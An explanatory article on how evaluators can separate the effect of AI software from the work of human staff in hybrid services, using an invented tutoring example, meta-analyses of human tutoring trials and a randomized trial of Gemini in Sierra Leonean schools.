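# Separating the contribution of AI from the work of human staff in evaluations

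## What it means to say that the AI caused the result

Many services that companies describe as artificial intelligence (AI) depend on people as well as software. Tutors edit the messages that a language model drafts for pupils, teachers keep pupils working at their screens, and remote staff advise driverless cars that get stuck. A hybrid system is a service whose results depend on both AI software and human staff. Evaluators usually measure the results of the whole system, but buyers and regulators often need to know what the software contributed and what would happen with fewer staff. Education researchers have long worked on this problem, because tutoring schemes and classroom software have nearly always involved staff.

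In an invented example, a company sells schools a maths tutoring service. When a pupil gets stuck, a language model drafts a hint, and one of the company's tutors reads the draft and sends, rewrites or discards it. At the end of the year, 70% of the pupils pass a test, against 50% in comparable classes that had only their normal lessons. The company advertises an AI tutor that raises the pass rate by 20 percentage points.

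If the classes were comparable, the 20-point difference is real, and a school that wants the same service with the same tutors has most of the information it needs. But the figures don't show how much the software contributed. The tutors might have reached 70% by writing every hint themselves, the model might have reached 70% with nobody checking it, or each might have done little without the other. Comparing the full service with normal lessons cannot show which of these explanations is correct, however many pupils take part.

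### What would have happened otherwise

To say that something caused a result is to compare what happened with what would have happened without it. *Causal Inference* (Hernán and Robins, 2024), a textbook with roots in epidemiology, defines a causal effect as a contrast between two outcomes for the same person, one with the treatment and one without. Only one of these outcomes can be observed. If a pupil got the hints, researchers can see whether that pupil passed, but not whether the same pupil would have passed without the hints. They therefore estimate an average effect, which is the proportion who would pass if every pupil in some population had the service, minus the proportion who would pass if none did.

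An average effect can hide the fact that a treatment helps some people and harms others. In the textbook's running example, half of an invented family of 20 would die with a heart transplant and half would die without one, so the average effect is zero, even though the operation would save six of them and kill six others. A tutoring service with a small average benefit could likewise be confusing some pupils who would otherwise have passed.

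Comparing users with non-users can be misleading when the two groups differ to begin with. Doctors tend to prescribe aspirin to people at high risk of heart disease, so in Hernán and Robins' illustration the people who take it die more often than the people who don't, even though the drug halves the risk of death. The same could happen in the tutoring service. If tutors rewrite hints most heavily for the pupils who are furthest behind, a chart of edits against test scores will make editing look harmful.

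Random assignment uses a coin toss, or a computer's version of one, to decide which pupils get the service, so their ability, their parents and their liking for maths have no influence on which group they land in. If the researchers mixed up the groups and gave the service to the wrong one, the result should be the same apart from chance differences, which matter less as the groups grow. The pass rate of the pupils without the service can therefore be used to estimate what the others would have achieved without it.

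Random assignment does not settle what "the service" consists of. In the textbook's example, "the effect of a heart transplant" has no definite value if surgeons differ in skill, so one has to specify who operates. This is most of the difficulty with a hybrid system. The tutoring service may have one effect when experienced teachers each look after 20 pupils and a very different one when trainees each look after 200. Pupils also affect one another through the staff they share, because a tutor who is replacing one pupil's bad hint is not reading other pupils' hints. Hernán and Robins call this interference and note that it is common in studies of educational programs. A trial with 200 pupils may therefore provide little evidence about the effect of a rollout to 20,000 with the same team.

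### Effect sizes, and who counts as a user

Test scores come on arbitrary scales, so researchers usually convert them to an effect size, which is the difference in average scores divided by the standard deviation (SD), a measure of how spread out the scores are. If pupils with a program average 53 marks and pupils without it average 50, and the SD is 15, the effect size is 3/15, or 0.20 SD. Kraft (2020), in *Interpreting Effect Sizes of Education Interventions*, collected 1,942 effect sizes from 747 randomized trials of education programs and found a median of 0.10 SD. Kraft proposes calling effects below 0.05 SD small and effects of 0.20 SD or more large. The median was 0.24 SD in trials with 100 pupils or fewer, but 0.03 SD in trials with more than 2,000.

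An effect size also depends on what the comparison group was getting, known as ordinary practice. Kraft gives the example of American preschools. In the early Perry Preschool study, almost all the comparison children stayed at home with their guardians. By the time of the Head Start study, most comparison children went to a childcare centre of some kind, which is one reason Perry shows larger effects. Similarly, the same AI tutor will look better in a school that had no tutors than in one that already had good ones.

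The intention-to-treat effect is the effect of being offered a program, averaged over everyone assigned to it, including pupils who never logged in. In a trial of intensive maths tutoring that Kraft discusses, only 41% of the students offered tutoring took it up. Offering the tutoring raised scores by 0.13 SD, and receiving it raised them by 0.23 SD. A school district deciding whether to launch the scheme should plan on 0.13 SD, unless it can get more students to take part.

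An as-used estimate, which compares people who used a program as much as its maker intended with other people, is weaker evidence. Nobody assigned those users to use the program that much, so the estimate can reflect differences between them and other people as well as the program's effect. Holt (2024), in *The 5 Percent Problem*, gathered several such estimates for maths software. Researchers at Khan Academy, a maths practice website, studied 99 school districts and reported an estimate of 0.26 SD for students who used the site as recommended, meaning at least 30 minutes a week. Those students made up 4.7% of the total. Even if the site produced the whole 0.26 SD and everyone else gained nothing, the average over all students would be about 0.01 SD. The site may not have produced all of it, since Holt suggests that students who keep up 30 minutes of practice a week might have done as well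 with pencil and paper.

Usage figures may also reflect the work of staff who got the pupils to log in. A Harvard study of DreamBox, another maths program, found that teachers' and schools' practices explained more of the variation in use than students' preferences did, Holt reports. Education researchers use the term implementation support for the training, coaching, scheduling, supervision and follow-up that get people to use a program properly. An as-used estimate attributes the results of all that work to the software.

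Intention-to-treat estimates can also mislead. Hernán and Robins describe a trial of two equally effective painkillers in which patients on ibuprofen stop taking it sooner because of a mild side effect, so ibuprofen appears less effective. Similarly, a trial of two equally good maths programs would favour the one that came with staff who phone the parents of absent pupils. The trial would correctly show that this package works better, but it would be wrong to conclude that the software itself is better.

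### Four conditions instead of two

To separate the software from the staff, researchers need to know what happens in four conditions: with neither, with the AI only, with the staff only, and with both. Suppose someone runs the invented tutoring service in all four ways, assigning pupils at random (a factorial trial), and gets these pass rates:

| | No AI | AI |
|---|---|---|
| **No staff** | 50% | 54% |
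| **Staff** | 60% | 70% |

All the pupils have their normal lessons, so the 50% is ordinary practice. With the AI only, the model's drafts go straight to the pupils. With the staff only, the same tutors work the same hours and write the hints from scratch. Four quantities follow by subtraction:

- The package effect, which compares the whole hybrid system with ordinary practice, is 70 − 50 = 20 points.
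- The AI-alone effect, the difference the AI makes when no staff support it, is 54 − 50 = 4 points.
- The added effect of the AI, the difference it makes when the same staff are present with and without it, is 70 − 60 = 10 points.
- The interaction, the amount by which the AI's effect changes when staff are present, is 10 − 4 = 6 points.

The interaction is the same size when measured by how much the tutors add. Tutors add 10 points without AI and 16 with it, which is again a difference of 6. Hernán and Robins emphasize that the two parts have equal status as treatments, so neither is merely background to the other. If the two separate effects simply added up, the full service would reach 50 + 4 + 10 = 64%. It reaches 70%, perhaps because tutors catch drafts that would have misled someone, or because a tutor who starts with a decent draft has time to look at the pupil's working.

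If the full service had reached only 62%, the interaction would have been negative, because the AI would have added 2 points alongside tutors but 4 without them. One would expect this if the AI and the tutors mostly helped the same pupils with the same problems. The sign of an interaction can also depend on whether effects are measured in points or ratios. The AI alone multiplies the pass rate by 1.08 and the tutors alone multiply it by 1.2, which together predict 64.8% for the full service, while adding their effects in points predicts 64%. A result of 64.5% would therefore be a positive interaction in points and a negative one in ratios. Points are the natural choice when the question is how many more pupils pass.

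*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments and found that, on average, humans and AI together did worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23 SD (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). Combining them brought gains where the humans were better than the AI and losses where the AI was better. Comparing a combination with its better partner is different from measuring the interaction, since a tutoring service at 62% would beat both the AI alone and the tutors alone and still have a negative interaction. The experiments also date from 2024 or before, when AI systems were far weaker, so the average is a poor guide to what a current model and a tutor would do together. The pattern of gains where humans are stronger and losses where the AI is stronger seems more likely to last. If it does, some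 combinations that now bring gains will bring losses as models improve.

Most real trials have two of the four conditions. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge decides whether an arrested person must deposit cash bail to be released. In a random subset of hearings, the judge saw a recommendation from the Public Safety Assessment, a scoring formula based on age and criminal history. The trial compared staff alone with staff and software together, so it measured the added effect of the software. The recommendation had almost no effect on how often the judge made wrong calls. The trial had no condition in which the formula decided by itself. But because the formula had produced a recommendation for every case, the researchers could work out limits on how well it would have done alone.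 They found that it would probably have done worse than the judge, mainly by requiring bail from people who would have stayed out of trouble.

### Why the AI has no single share of the credit

The share of the 20 points in the table that is due to the AI depends on the measure. The AI-alone effect is 4 points, or 20%, while the added effect is 10 points, or 50%. Neither measure splits the 20 points exactly between the AI and the tutors. The AI alone and the tutors alone account for 4 + 10 = 14 points, which leaves 6 unassigned. If each instead gets credit for what the service would lose without it, the total is 10 + 16 = 26 points, which is 6 too many. Those 6 points exist only when the AI and the tutors are both present, and more data would not show how to divide them.

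Such a sum can still be divided with a well-known rule that Lloyd Shapley devised for games in which players cooperate. *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics* (Shapley, 1967) describes the rule as measuring what a player can expect to add to a coalition that forms at random. Each part's share is the average of what it adds when the parts are introduced one at a time, in every possible order. If the AI comes first, it adds 4 points and the tutors then add 16. If the tutors come first, they add 10 and the AI adds another 10. The averages are 7 points for the AI and 13 for the tutors, so each is credited with half of the 6-point interaction.

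*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) sets out the conditions that only this rule meets: players who always contribute equally get equal credit, a player who never adds anything gets none, and credits from two games add up when the games are combined. That may be good enough for sharing a bonus between departments, but the paper also shows that the shares change with who counts as a player. It shows this for the inputs to a predictive model, and the same problem arises in tutoring. If the service has two tutors, either of whom could do the whole job, and the calculation counts them as two players, the AI's credit rises from 7 points to 8, and each tutor gets 6. If the job needs both tutors, the AI's credit falls from 7 to 6 instead, even though the pass rates are the same in every case.

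The 7 and the 13 are not forecasts. If the tutors leave, the pass rate falls 16 points, from 70% to 54%, and the school keeps a gain of 4 points. A school that read "7 points from the AI" as the gain it would keep after dismissing the tutors would overestimate that gain by 3 points.

Counting contributions in a log of the work has a similar problem, because the AI's share depends on which kind of contribution one counts. *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions* (Kim, Mindel and colleagues, 2026) traced who had contributed what in 638 records of people working with language models. The models accounted for only 11–26% of the contributions that shaped the goals of the work, but for substantially more of the detailed requirements beneath those goals. The people involved are not reliable judges either. When participants in a user study saw this kind of analysis, their ratings of who had contributed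 what changed by nearly 2 points on a 5-point scale. *When No One Owns the Judgment* (2026), a workshop paper, argues that a record of contributions cannot determine who is responsible when a judgment that AI helped to shape does harm.

The bail trial shows how misleading it can be to judge a tool's effect by how often decisions match its recommendations. The judge's decision matched the formula's recommendation in about 75% of the hearings where the judge saw it, and in about 70% of the hearings where the judge did not. A vendor could present the first figure as evidence that the tool guided three in four decisions, even though decisions matched almost as often without it. A tutoring company's count of the drafts its tutors sent unedited has the same limitation, because it doesn't show how often the tutors would have written much the same thing themselves.

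### The jobs that staff do

"Staff" covers at least five jobs, and each of them can mislead an evaluator in its own way.

In the simplest case, people perform the task. For example, a tutor writes the hint and the software delivers it. The AI-alone effect is then close to zero, no matter how much the tutor and software achieve together. Prosecutors have accused some companies of passing off this kind of arrangement as automation.

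Staff may instead approve the software's output. A tutor who reads every draft and changes one in fifty has a low intervention rate (how often staff act on the system, here per message) and can look dispensable. How much the tutor contributes depends on what those changes correct. Removing the tutor would make little difference if the changes only fix clumsy phrases, but a good deal if they fix wrong methods that pupils would otherwise use in the exam. Approval also complicates the four conditions, because people employed to approve drafts have nothing to do without AI, so researchers must decide what the staff-only condition consists of.

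Third, staff step in when the model gets stuck in a loop or a pupil writes something alarming. These cases are rare, so removing this help might barely change the average pass rate while leaving a few pupils much worse off.

Evaluators can easily overlook staff correcting the AI's records afterwards. Suppose the model marks some right answers wrong, and a clerk fixes the marks each evening before anyone analyses the data. The pupils got bad feedback, but the evaluator sees only the corrected marks. Measuring an outcome that the company's staff never handle, such as state exam results, guards against this.

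Finally, people motivate and supervise the users, such as the teacher who walks around the room and the coordinator who chases absentees. Many of them do not work for the company, and message logs do not record their efforts. It is also easy to include their work in the AI-only condition unintentionally. If a teacher is keeping the class on task while the unedited hints arrive, the 54% is the result of the AI plus a teacher.

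### Which comparison answers which question

A school that plans to keep its tutors and is considering giving them the software should look at the added effect of the AI (70% compared with 60%). A school with no tutors that is buying the whole service should look at the effect of the package (70% compared with 50%) and make sure the contract requires the trial's staffing levels.

For a buyer who will run the software without staff, the relevant figure is the AI-alone effect, a pass rate of 54% against 50%. For a buyer who plans to replace its current tutors, the comparison is 54% against 60%, a fall of 6 points. The pass rate falls even though the AI helps in both rows of the table, so evidence that the AI works can be a bad reason to dismiss staff.

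A regulator cares more about harm than pass rates, and has to consider what happens when staff are ill, overloaded or gone. It therefore needs to compare the number of serious failures in the service as sold, in ordinary practice, and with the AI alone. It also needs to count harm among the people who actually used the system. Hernán and Robins warn that an intention-to-treat estimate can make a dangerous treatment look safe if most of the people assigned to it stopped before it could hurt them. Testing the AI alone on the public would often be unethical, but a company can keep every draft from before a tutor edited it, and an outside examiner can count the drafts that would have caused harm.

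## Pooled trials of human tutoring

Hundreds of randomized trials have compared pupils given a human tutor with pupils given ordinary practice. In the invented maths service, this corresponds to comparing the 60% pass rate with tutors only to the 50% pass rate with neither tutors nor AI. People who build and sell AI tutors often use human tutoring as their standard, but its measured effect ranges from 2 SD to zero, depending on the tutors, the test and the size of the program.

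### Bloom's two standard deviations

In his 1984 essay "The 2 Sigma Problem", Benjamin Bloom, an educational psychologist at the University of Chicago, claimed that tutoring could raise achievement by two standard deviations (sigmas), which would take an average pupil to the 98th percentile. Since giving every pupil a tutor was impractical, he challenged researchers to find cheaper methods that came close.

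*Two-Sigma Tutoring* (von Hippel, 2024) recounts how software developers took up the challenge. In 2001, Albert Corbett of Carnegie Mellon University claimed that computer tutors were solving the two-sigma problem. In 2023, Sal Khan, the founder of Khan Academy, promoted the launch of its AI tutor, Khanmigo, with a talk called "The Two Sigma Solution". *One Click Away*, a report on a trial of Khanmigo, observes that promoters of generative AI still promise a personal tutor for every student.

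A gain of 2 SD is 20 times the median effect in Kraft's collection of education trials. In middle and high school, it amounts to roughly five years of learning. Bloom's evidence for it came almost entirely from two doctoral dissertations, by Joanne Anania and Arthur Burke. Bloom cited a review as the source for the essay's table of effects, but that review reported an effect of 0.40 SD for tutoring.

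Anania and Burke each ran a small, three-week randomized experiment. Fourth and fifth graders learned probability and eighth graders learned cartography, topics chosen because they were new to the pupils. Some pupils learned in an ordinary class, some in a class that used mastery learning, and some from tutors. On the final test, the tutored pupils scored about 2 SD higher than the pupils in ordinary classes. Von Hippel reviewed both dissertations and considers the result real, but found that the tutored pupils had received a good deal besides tutoring.

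The test covered only the three weeks' material, and a large gain is easier to produce when pupils start from zero. The tutors had training and coaching that the other teachers did not get, and tutoring replaced classroom lessons instead of adding to them. All pupils took a quiz at the end of each unit, but tutored pupils who scored below 80% (in Anania's experiment) or 90% (in Burke's) got help with what they had missed and then took a second quiz with new questions. If they fell short again, they got more help and another quiz. According to Burke, this gave tutored pupils about an hour more instruction a week than the ordinary classes had.

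The mastery-learning group received only part of this bundle. Those pupils had whole-class teaching with feedback and retesting but no tutor, and they scored about 1.1 SD above the ordinary classes. The tutored pupils scored about 0.9 SD higher still. More than half of the 2 SD advantage therefore came with feedback and retesting, which a class teacher can provide.

Anania and Burke ran three of the four conditions needed for a full separation: neither tutoring nor feedback, feedback only, and both. No pupils had a tutor without the extra quizzes. The 0.9 SD is therefore the effect of adding tutors to the feedback routine, and tutors alone might have achieved more or less. Bloom thought that tutored pupils needed very little corrective work, which would mean that tutors alone could have come close to 2 SD. Von Hippel rejects this, because tutored pupils' scores in Anania's experiment rose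 between the first quiz and the retest by 11 percentage points in week one, 20 in week two and 30 in week three. Those rises show that the pupils benefited from the corrections, but not whether a good tutor would have made the same corrections without a formal quiz.

The split matters for AI tutors because software can run a cycle of quizzes, feedback and retesting without staff. Von Hippel thinks programs such as ASSISTments and MATHia, which Bloom's challenge partly inspired, use that cycle more than they imitate a tutor. A program might reproduce much of the 1.1 SD on a narrow test while doing little of what a human tutor does.

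### Averages over many trials

Two years before Bloom's essay, Peter Cohen, James Kulik and Chen-Lin Kulik pooled 65 studies of tutoring and found an average effect of about 0.33 SD. Only one of these, a dissertation experiment with 32 tutored students, found an effect of 2 SD. The average effect was 0.84 SD on narrow tests that the researchers wrote and 0.27 SD on standardised tests. The 0.9 SD that tutors added in Anania's and Burke's experiments was therefore about normal for a narrow test. If it shrank in the same proportion on a standardised test, it would be about 0.29 SD (0.9 × 0.27/0.84). This conversion is rough because the two averages come from different sets of studies, but the result is close to what later reviews found.

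In *The Promise of Tutoring for PreK–12 Learning*, Nickow, Oreopoulos and Quan (2024) pooled 89 randomized trials and found an average effect of 0.29 SD. Their 2020 working paper had reported 0.37 SD, and this was the figure in circulation when American schools were looking for ways to make up learning lost in the pandemic. In *High-dosage tutoring was supposed to transform learning. What happened?*, Barnum (2026) recalls the promise that regular tutoring during the school day might lift an average student to the 65th percentile.

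Kraft, Schueler and Falken (2024), in *What Impacts Should We Expect from Tutoring at Scale?*, asked what a school district should expect from a large program. They collected 265 randomized trials, leaving out software that pupils used without a tutor, and found an average effect of 0.42 SD. But most of the trials had tutored fewer than 100 pupils, and the effects were smaller in larger programs:

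| Pupils assigned to tutoring | Trials | Average effect, all trials (SD) | Average effect, US programs and standardised tests only (SD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 100 | 157 | 0.55 | 0.44 |
| 100 to 399 | 79 | 0.32 | 0.30 |
| 400 to 999 | 20 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| 1,000 or more | 9 | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| All sizes | 265 | 0.42 | 0.35 |

The last column is the best guide for an American district, but its estimate for the largest programs is imprecise. The standard error is 0.154 SD, about as large as the estimate itself, so the data are compatible with no effect or with an effect as large as the overall average. The estimate of 0.21 SD for programs of 400 to 999 pupils is more precise, but individual programs vary, and the researchers' prediction interval for a single program runs from 0.06 to 0.37 SD. These figures come from the October 2024 working paper; *Review of Educational Research* published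 *What Impacts Should We Expect From Tutoring at Scale?* in June 2026.

Large programs studied without random assignment have also had small effects. Kraft and colleagues cite a study of eight American districts in 2022–23, where tutoring and small-group teaching for more than 12,000 pupils had estimated effects of 0.03 SD in maths and 0.07 SD in reading, neither distinguishable from zero. In Britain's National Tutoring Programme, the estimates were 0.06 SD in maths and 0.03 SD in English for pupils in years 3 to 6, and about zero for those in years 10 and 11.

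### Tests that researchers write themselves

The gap that Cohen and the Kuliks found between narrow and standardised tests is common across education research. Wolf and Harbatkin examined it in 2023 with data from the What Works Clearinghouse, the US government's collection of education studies. According to Gilbert and Soland's summary of that work in *Mechanisms of Effect Size Differences Between Researcher Developed and Independently Developed Outcomes* (2026), effects were larger on tests the researchers had developed, even among studies of similar quality, and differences in the programs, the pupils or how schools carried out the programs did not explain the gap. In the tutoring trials that Kraft and colleagues pooled, effects were 0.22 SD larger on researchers' own tests than on independent tests, with other recorded features held equal.

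The most likely reason is that researchers test what the program taught. Suppose tutors spend a term on fractions and raise the chance that a pupil gets a fractions question right by 20 percentage points. The average score then rises by 20 points on a test made up of fractions questions, but by only 2 points on a state exam where one question in ten is about fractions. The test can match the tutoring even more closely if the tutors use the same wording as the test.

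Gilbert and Soland looked for signs of this in pupils' answers to individual questions, using 54 outcomes from 32 trials. Effects were 0.14 SD larger on the researchers' own tests. They were also larger on tests where a program helped much more with some questions than with others, as one would expect if a few questions closely matched the teaching. Allowing for this variation between questions reduced the gap only to 0.12 SD, so most of it remains unexplained. Even so, in one trial from another study that they cite, dropping a single question cut the effect by 40%.

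An independent test can understate what pupils learned if it covers too little of what the program taught. A school that wants pupils to master fractions may reasonably care about a fractions test. But a company that claims to improve maths in general needs an independent test, especially if it paid for the study.

### Why larger programs have smaller effects

Some of the decline may arise because an effect size is the gain in scores divided by their SD. About 89% of the studies that Kraft and colleagues pooled were of programs for low-performing pupils, whose scores vary less than those of pupils in general. If tutoring adds 3 marks, the effect size is 0.20 using an SD of 15 for all pupils, but 0.30 using an SD of 10 for the pupils in the trial. Small programs may select their pupils more narrowly than large ones do, which would inflate their effect sizes more.

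Selective reporting is another possibility. If small trials with disappointing results went unpublished, the published ones would tend to show large effects and would cluster just past the threshold for statistical significance. Kraft and colleagues found little evidence of either pattern. They did find that effects averaged 0.45 SD in peer-reviewed journals and 0.22 SD in other reports. But the other reports tend to be more recent, and recent trials have smaller effects in general, so this difference isn't clear evidence of selective reporting.

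Large programs also give each pupil less intensive tutoring. They are about 10 percentage points less likely than the smallest programs to offer one-to-one tutoring, and those with 1,000 or more pupils planned 27 hours of tutoring on average, against 39 hours in programs with 100 to 399. Hours can't fully explain why larger programs have smaller effects, since the smallest programs planned only 30 hours and had the largest effects. In the ten studies that experimentally varied the number of pupils per tutor, smaller groups usually did better, but often by too little to rule out chance. In *Tutoring*, a review of the field, Loeb and Robinson attribute a substantial share of the decline to fewer hours and larger groups. When Kraft and colleagues controlled for these and many other features of the programs and studies, the link between program size and effect weakened by only about 30%. But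 their data were on planned hours, which can be far more than pupils received.

Small programs also had larger shares of English learners, pupils in special education and pupils from low-income families. Earlier research suggests that low-performing pupils and those from poorer families gain more from tutoring, so the average effect may fall as a program expands to pupils who need it less.

The remaining possible explanation is implementation, which most trials of tutoring do not measure directly. Among programs that followed the usual recommendations, such as in-person sessions during school hours at least three times a week, the average effect was 18% lower in those with 100 to 399 pupils than in the smallest ones. Among all programs, it was 42% lower. Only one program with 1,000 or more pupils followed all the recommendations, so there is almost no evidence on whether they help maintain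 the effect at that size.

### Large trials since the pandemic

In a Texas trial, a tutoring program fell far short of its plan. In 2021 the state required at least 30 hours of extra teaching for pupils who had not met certain standards. One district offered online sessions in which a human tutor taught three pupils at a time on average, and researchers randomly assigned 3,398 pupils to this tutoring or to the district's other forms of help. *Interpreting Null Effects in Education* (Huffaker, Robinson and colleagues, 2026) reports no effect in maths or on a low-stakes reading test, and an effect of −0.09 SD on the state reading test.

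De Bruyckere (2026) reports in *About tutoring* that problems with recruiting and screening tutors delayed the start of the sessions until the second half of the school year. Pupils who attended at least one session received about 10 of the intended 30 hours, and most pupils had a different tutor each time. The sessions had little connection with what the curriculum required, especially in reading. The comparison pupils had extra help from teachers or software, but the researchers found little convincing evidence that this explained the result.

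The trial can't establish that tutoring works and the district failed to deliver it, because nobody randomly assigned pupils to 10 hours or 30, or to one tutor or many. Schools and grades where pupils received more tutoring showed signs of a benefit on one reading test but none in maths. De Bruyckere warns that people tend to credit the program when it succeeds and blame its implementation when it fails, which makes faults in the program itself hard to discover. Kraft and colleagues ask whether a program really works if it becomes systematically harder to carry out as it grows. For a district that must run the program with the staff it can hire, poor delivery is part of the effect.

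Other recent American results are also modest. Kraft and colleagues report a study without random assignment in Nashville, where the school district hired its own teachers as tutors and pupils attended often. It found a gain of 0.09 SD in reading and none in maths. *Beyond the One-Teacher Model* (Huffaker, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two trials of tutoring by classroom assistants in early maths and reading. The offer of tutoring did not raise overall achievement in either trial. Recent results may be weak partly because ordinary practice has improved. The Hechinger Report notes that pupils in comparison groups often got no extra help before the pandemic, whereas afterwards many schools gave extra maths and reading periods to everyone.

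A Danish trial had a much better result. *Helping the Many by Tutoring the Few* reports on a trial that randomly assigned 81 schools with 2,583 kindergartners. In each school that got the program, the school's own staff tutored a few children. Decoding, the skill of turning letters into sounds, improved by 0.38 SD among the children the tutoring was designed for, and their untutored classmates gained at least 0.19 SD. Most trials compare tutored and untutored children within the same school, so they would count the classmates' gain as part of ordinary practice and underestimate the effect of tutoring. Such spillovers could account for some of the decline with scale if large programs tutor a bigger share of each class, but large programs may just cover more schools.

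### When an AI "matches human tutors"

A claim that an AI matches human tutors means little until the company specifies which tutors. *AI Tutoring is Not a Monolith*, a guide from Stanford University's SCALE Initiative, attributes gains of three to more than 15 months of learning to intensive human tutoring. Results have also varied widely within Chicago. Von Hippel reports that when four large districts, including Chicago, bought private tutoring for disadvantaged pupils in 2008–12, pupils averaged half an hour a week with a tutor, and the gain in Chicago was 0.06 SD. Some of the city's high schools later brought in Saga Education, whose tutors trained for 100 hours and taught two pupils at a time for 45 minutes a day. Saga's tutoring raised maths scores by 0.16 to 0.37 SD.

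In the trials that Kraft and colleagues pooled, online human tutoring had an average effect of 0.07 SD, based on only six studies, compared with 0.44 SD for in-person tutoring. Other differences between the programs seem to explain the gap, but a company that picks the online average as its standard is still choosing a very low one, since even tutoring by other pupils had an average effect of 0.36 SD.

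The test and the size of the trial have to be comparable too. Suppose a company gives an AI tutor to 80 pupils and finds a gain of 0.35 SD on a test that it wrote itself. Human tutors averaged 0.55 SD in trials of that size, even with standardised tests included, so the AI did considerably worse than they do under similar conditions. The company could still claim that its product matches human tutors, because 0.35 SD is the overall average for American programs on standardised tests. A poor comparison can also make an AI tutor look worse than it is. One that raises state exam scores by 0.10 SD among 5,000 pupils is doing about as well as human tutors have done in recent large programs, but it looks like a failure when compared with Bloom's 2 SD.

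Another mismatch arises when companies report only on pupils who used the product as intended. The averages for human tutoring mostly measure the effect of being offered tutoring. Nearly everyone in the small early programs took up the offer, so Loeb and Robinson consider those estimates close to the effect of receiving tutoring. They note that far fewer students tend to take up AI-based or optional tutoring. Counting only pupils who used an AI tutor as intended therefore leaves out the loss from those who didn't, which the averages for human tutoring include.

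The most direct evidence would come from a trial that randomly assigns pupils to the AI or to human tutors and gives everyone the same independent test. But a small trial that finds no significant difference does not show that the AI is as effective as human tutors. With 100 pupils in each group and no adjustment for earlier scores, the margin of error on the difference is about 0.28 SD either way. Even if both groups had the same average score, human tutors could still be better by about 0.28 SD, which is nearly as large as the average effect of human tutoring in Nickow and colleagues' review.

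## Trials of a whole program against ordinary teaching

Governments and companies that test AI in schools usually compare a whole program with ordinary practice. In the invented maths service, this means comparing the 70% pass rate with the 50% rate. The AI comes with other changes: teachers get training, lessons take a new form, someone looks after the computers, and pupils may get extra hours. Random assignment can give a sound estimate of the combined effect. Evaluators can learn about the AI itself only if they check which of the changes the comparison group also had.

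### Gemini lessons in Sierra Leone

Google designed the Guided Learning feature of its AI model, Gemini, to lead pupils towards an answer with questions and hints. Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports a trial of the feature in 12 junior secondary schools in Port Loko District, Sierra Leone. Google led the research project overall, while Fab AI, an education technology organisation, led the evaluation of its effect on learning.

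The trial covered 48 maths classes and 1,763 pupils aged 13 or over. Within each school and grade, the researchers randomly assigned about half of the classes to use Gemini in two of their four weekly maths lessons, for a planned total of 12 hours over eight weeks. The other classes carried on with their normal lessons. All the teachers had the same day of training on Gemini beforehand, and many taught classes of both kinds, so neither the training nor the quality of the teachers is likely to explain a difference between the groups. Several other things did differ:

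| | Gemini classes | Comparison classes |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher training on Gemini | One day | One day |
| Scheduled maths lessons | Four a week | Four a week |
| Pupils using Gemini | In two lessons a week | No |
| Pupils working in pairs at a tablet or computer | In Gemini lessons | No |
| Four-part lesson with questions written in advance | In Gemini lessons | Not required |
| On-site help with devices | Yes | Not needed |

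In a Gemini lesson, the teacher introduced the topic. Pupils then worked in pairs, one typing to Gemini and the other taking notes, while the teacher helped those who were stuck. Afterwards the class discussed the work and the teacher summed up. Some of these activities might raise scores without any AI. Google and Fab AI write that the teachers' contributions were as essential as Gemini's. That is plausible, but the trial can't confirm it, because no class had the redesigned lessons without Gemini, or Gemini without a teacher.

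EducAid, a charity that runs schools in Sierra Leone, stationed a monitor in each of the 12 schools for the whole trial. The monitors charged the devices, fixed technical problems and recorded whether lessons took place. According to the technical report, they generally stayed outside the classroom unless something broke. The trial's registration, Khawar, Ogando Portela and Valdes Aspillaga's *Rapid Evaluation of the Impact of Gemini Guided Learning on Students’ Mathematics* (2025), gave them a larger role, which included helping teachers deliver lessons every day. In focus groups, nine teachers complained about the internet or the power supply, and one said the connection normally failed until a monitor stepped in. A ministry that expanded the program without monitors might therefore get a smaller effect.

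Some of Gemini's effect may also have come through the teachers. Thirteen of them said they used it to prepare lessons, and twelve said they had learned from it themselves. If a teacher explains fractions better after using Gemini, the improvement is partly due to the AI but not to the pupils' chats with it. The teacher might also explain fractions better to a comparison class, which would make the measured effect too small.

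The timetable was meant to give the Gemini and comparison classes the same amount of maths, but it may not have done so everywhere. Four lessons a week come to 24 hours over eight weeks, and some classes used Gemini for longer than that. Those classes either spent almost all their maths lessons on Gemini or had extra lessons. A teacher of a comparison class also reported organising extra lessons outside school hours to help the pupils keep up.

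The outcome data are good. Oxford MeasurEd, a separate consultancy, wrote the tests and scored them without knowing which classes had used Gemini, and pupils took them on paper. Of the pupils who took the first test, 93.3% in the Gemini classes and 90.7% in the comparison classes also took the last one. This gap is statistically significant in the technical report's analysis, although correlation between attrition and treatment is marked "No" in the trial's entry in the AEA RCT Registry (2026). A gap of under three percentage points is unlikely to account for the result.

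### The 60th percentile and the 64th

The intention-to-treat effect was 0.258 SD, enough to move a pupil from the 50th percentile to the 60th. With only 48 classes, the estimate is imprecise (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.49 SD). In Fab AI's analysis plan for the *Rapid Evaluation*, the evaluators had committed to reading this estimate together with a simpler one that does not adjust for pupils' earlier scores. The simpler estimate was 0.216 SD and not statistically significant. The adjusted figure is probably better, because the Gemini classes had started about 0.17 SD behind in maths. But the technical report's summary gives only the adjusted figure, and a reader who saw both would be less sure of the result.

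Google presents a larger effect on its website for cloud-computing customers, saying that pupils who used Guided Learning for at least 12 hours got a boost equivalent to moving from the 50th percentile to the 64th. The technical report gives the corresponding estimate as 0.380 SD and shows that 69% of the pupils in Gemini classes reached 12 hours.

The researchers estimated the 0.380 SD gain using instrumental variables, a method that here relies on the random assignment of classes. Simply comparing pupils who reached 12 hours with everyone else would have mixed up the program's effect with the pupils' diligence. The Gemini classes gained 0.258 SD on average. If the whole gain went to the 69% of pupils who reached 12 hours, those pupils must have gained about 0.258/0.69 = 0.37 SD each. The full calculation also adjusts for differences between schools and in earlier scores, and gives 0.380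 SD.

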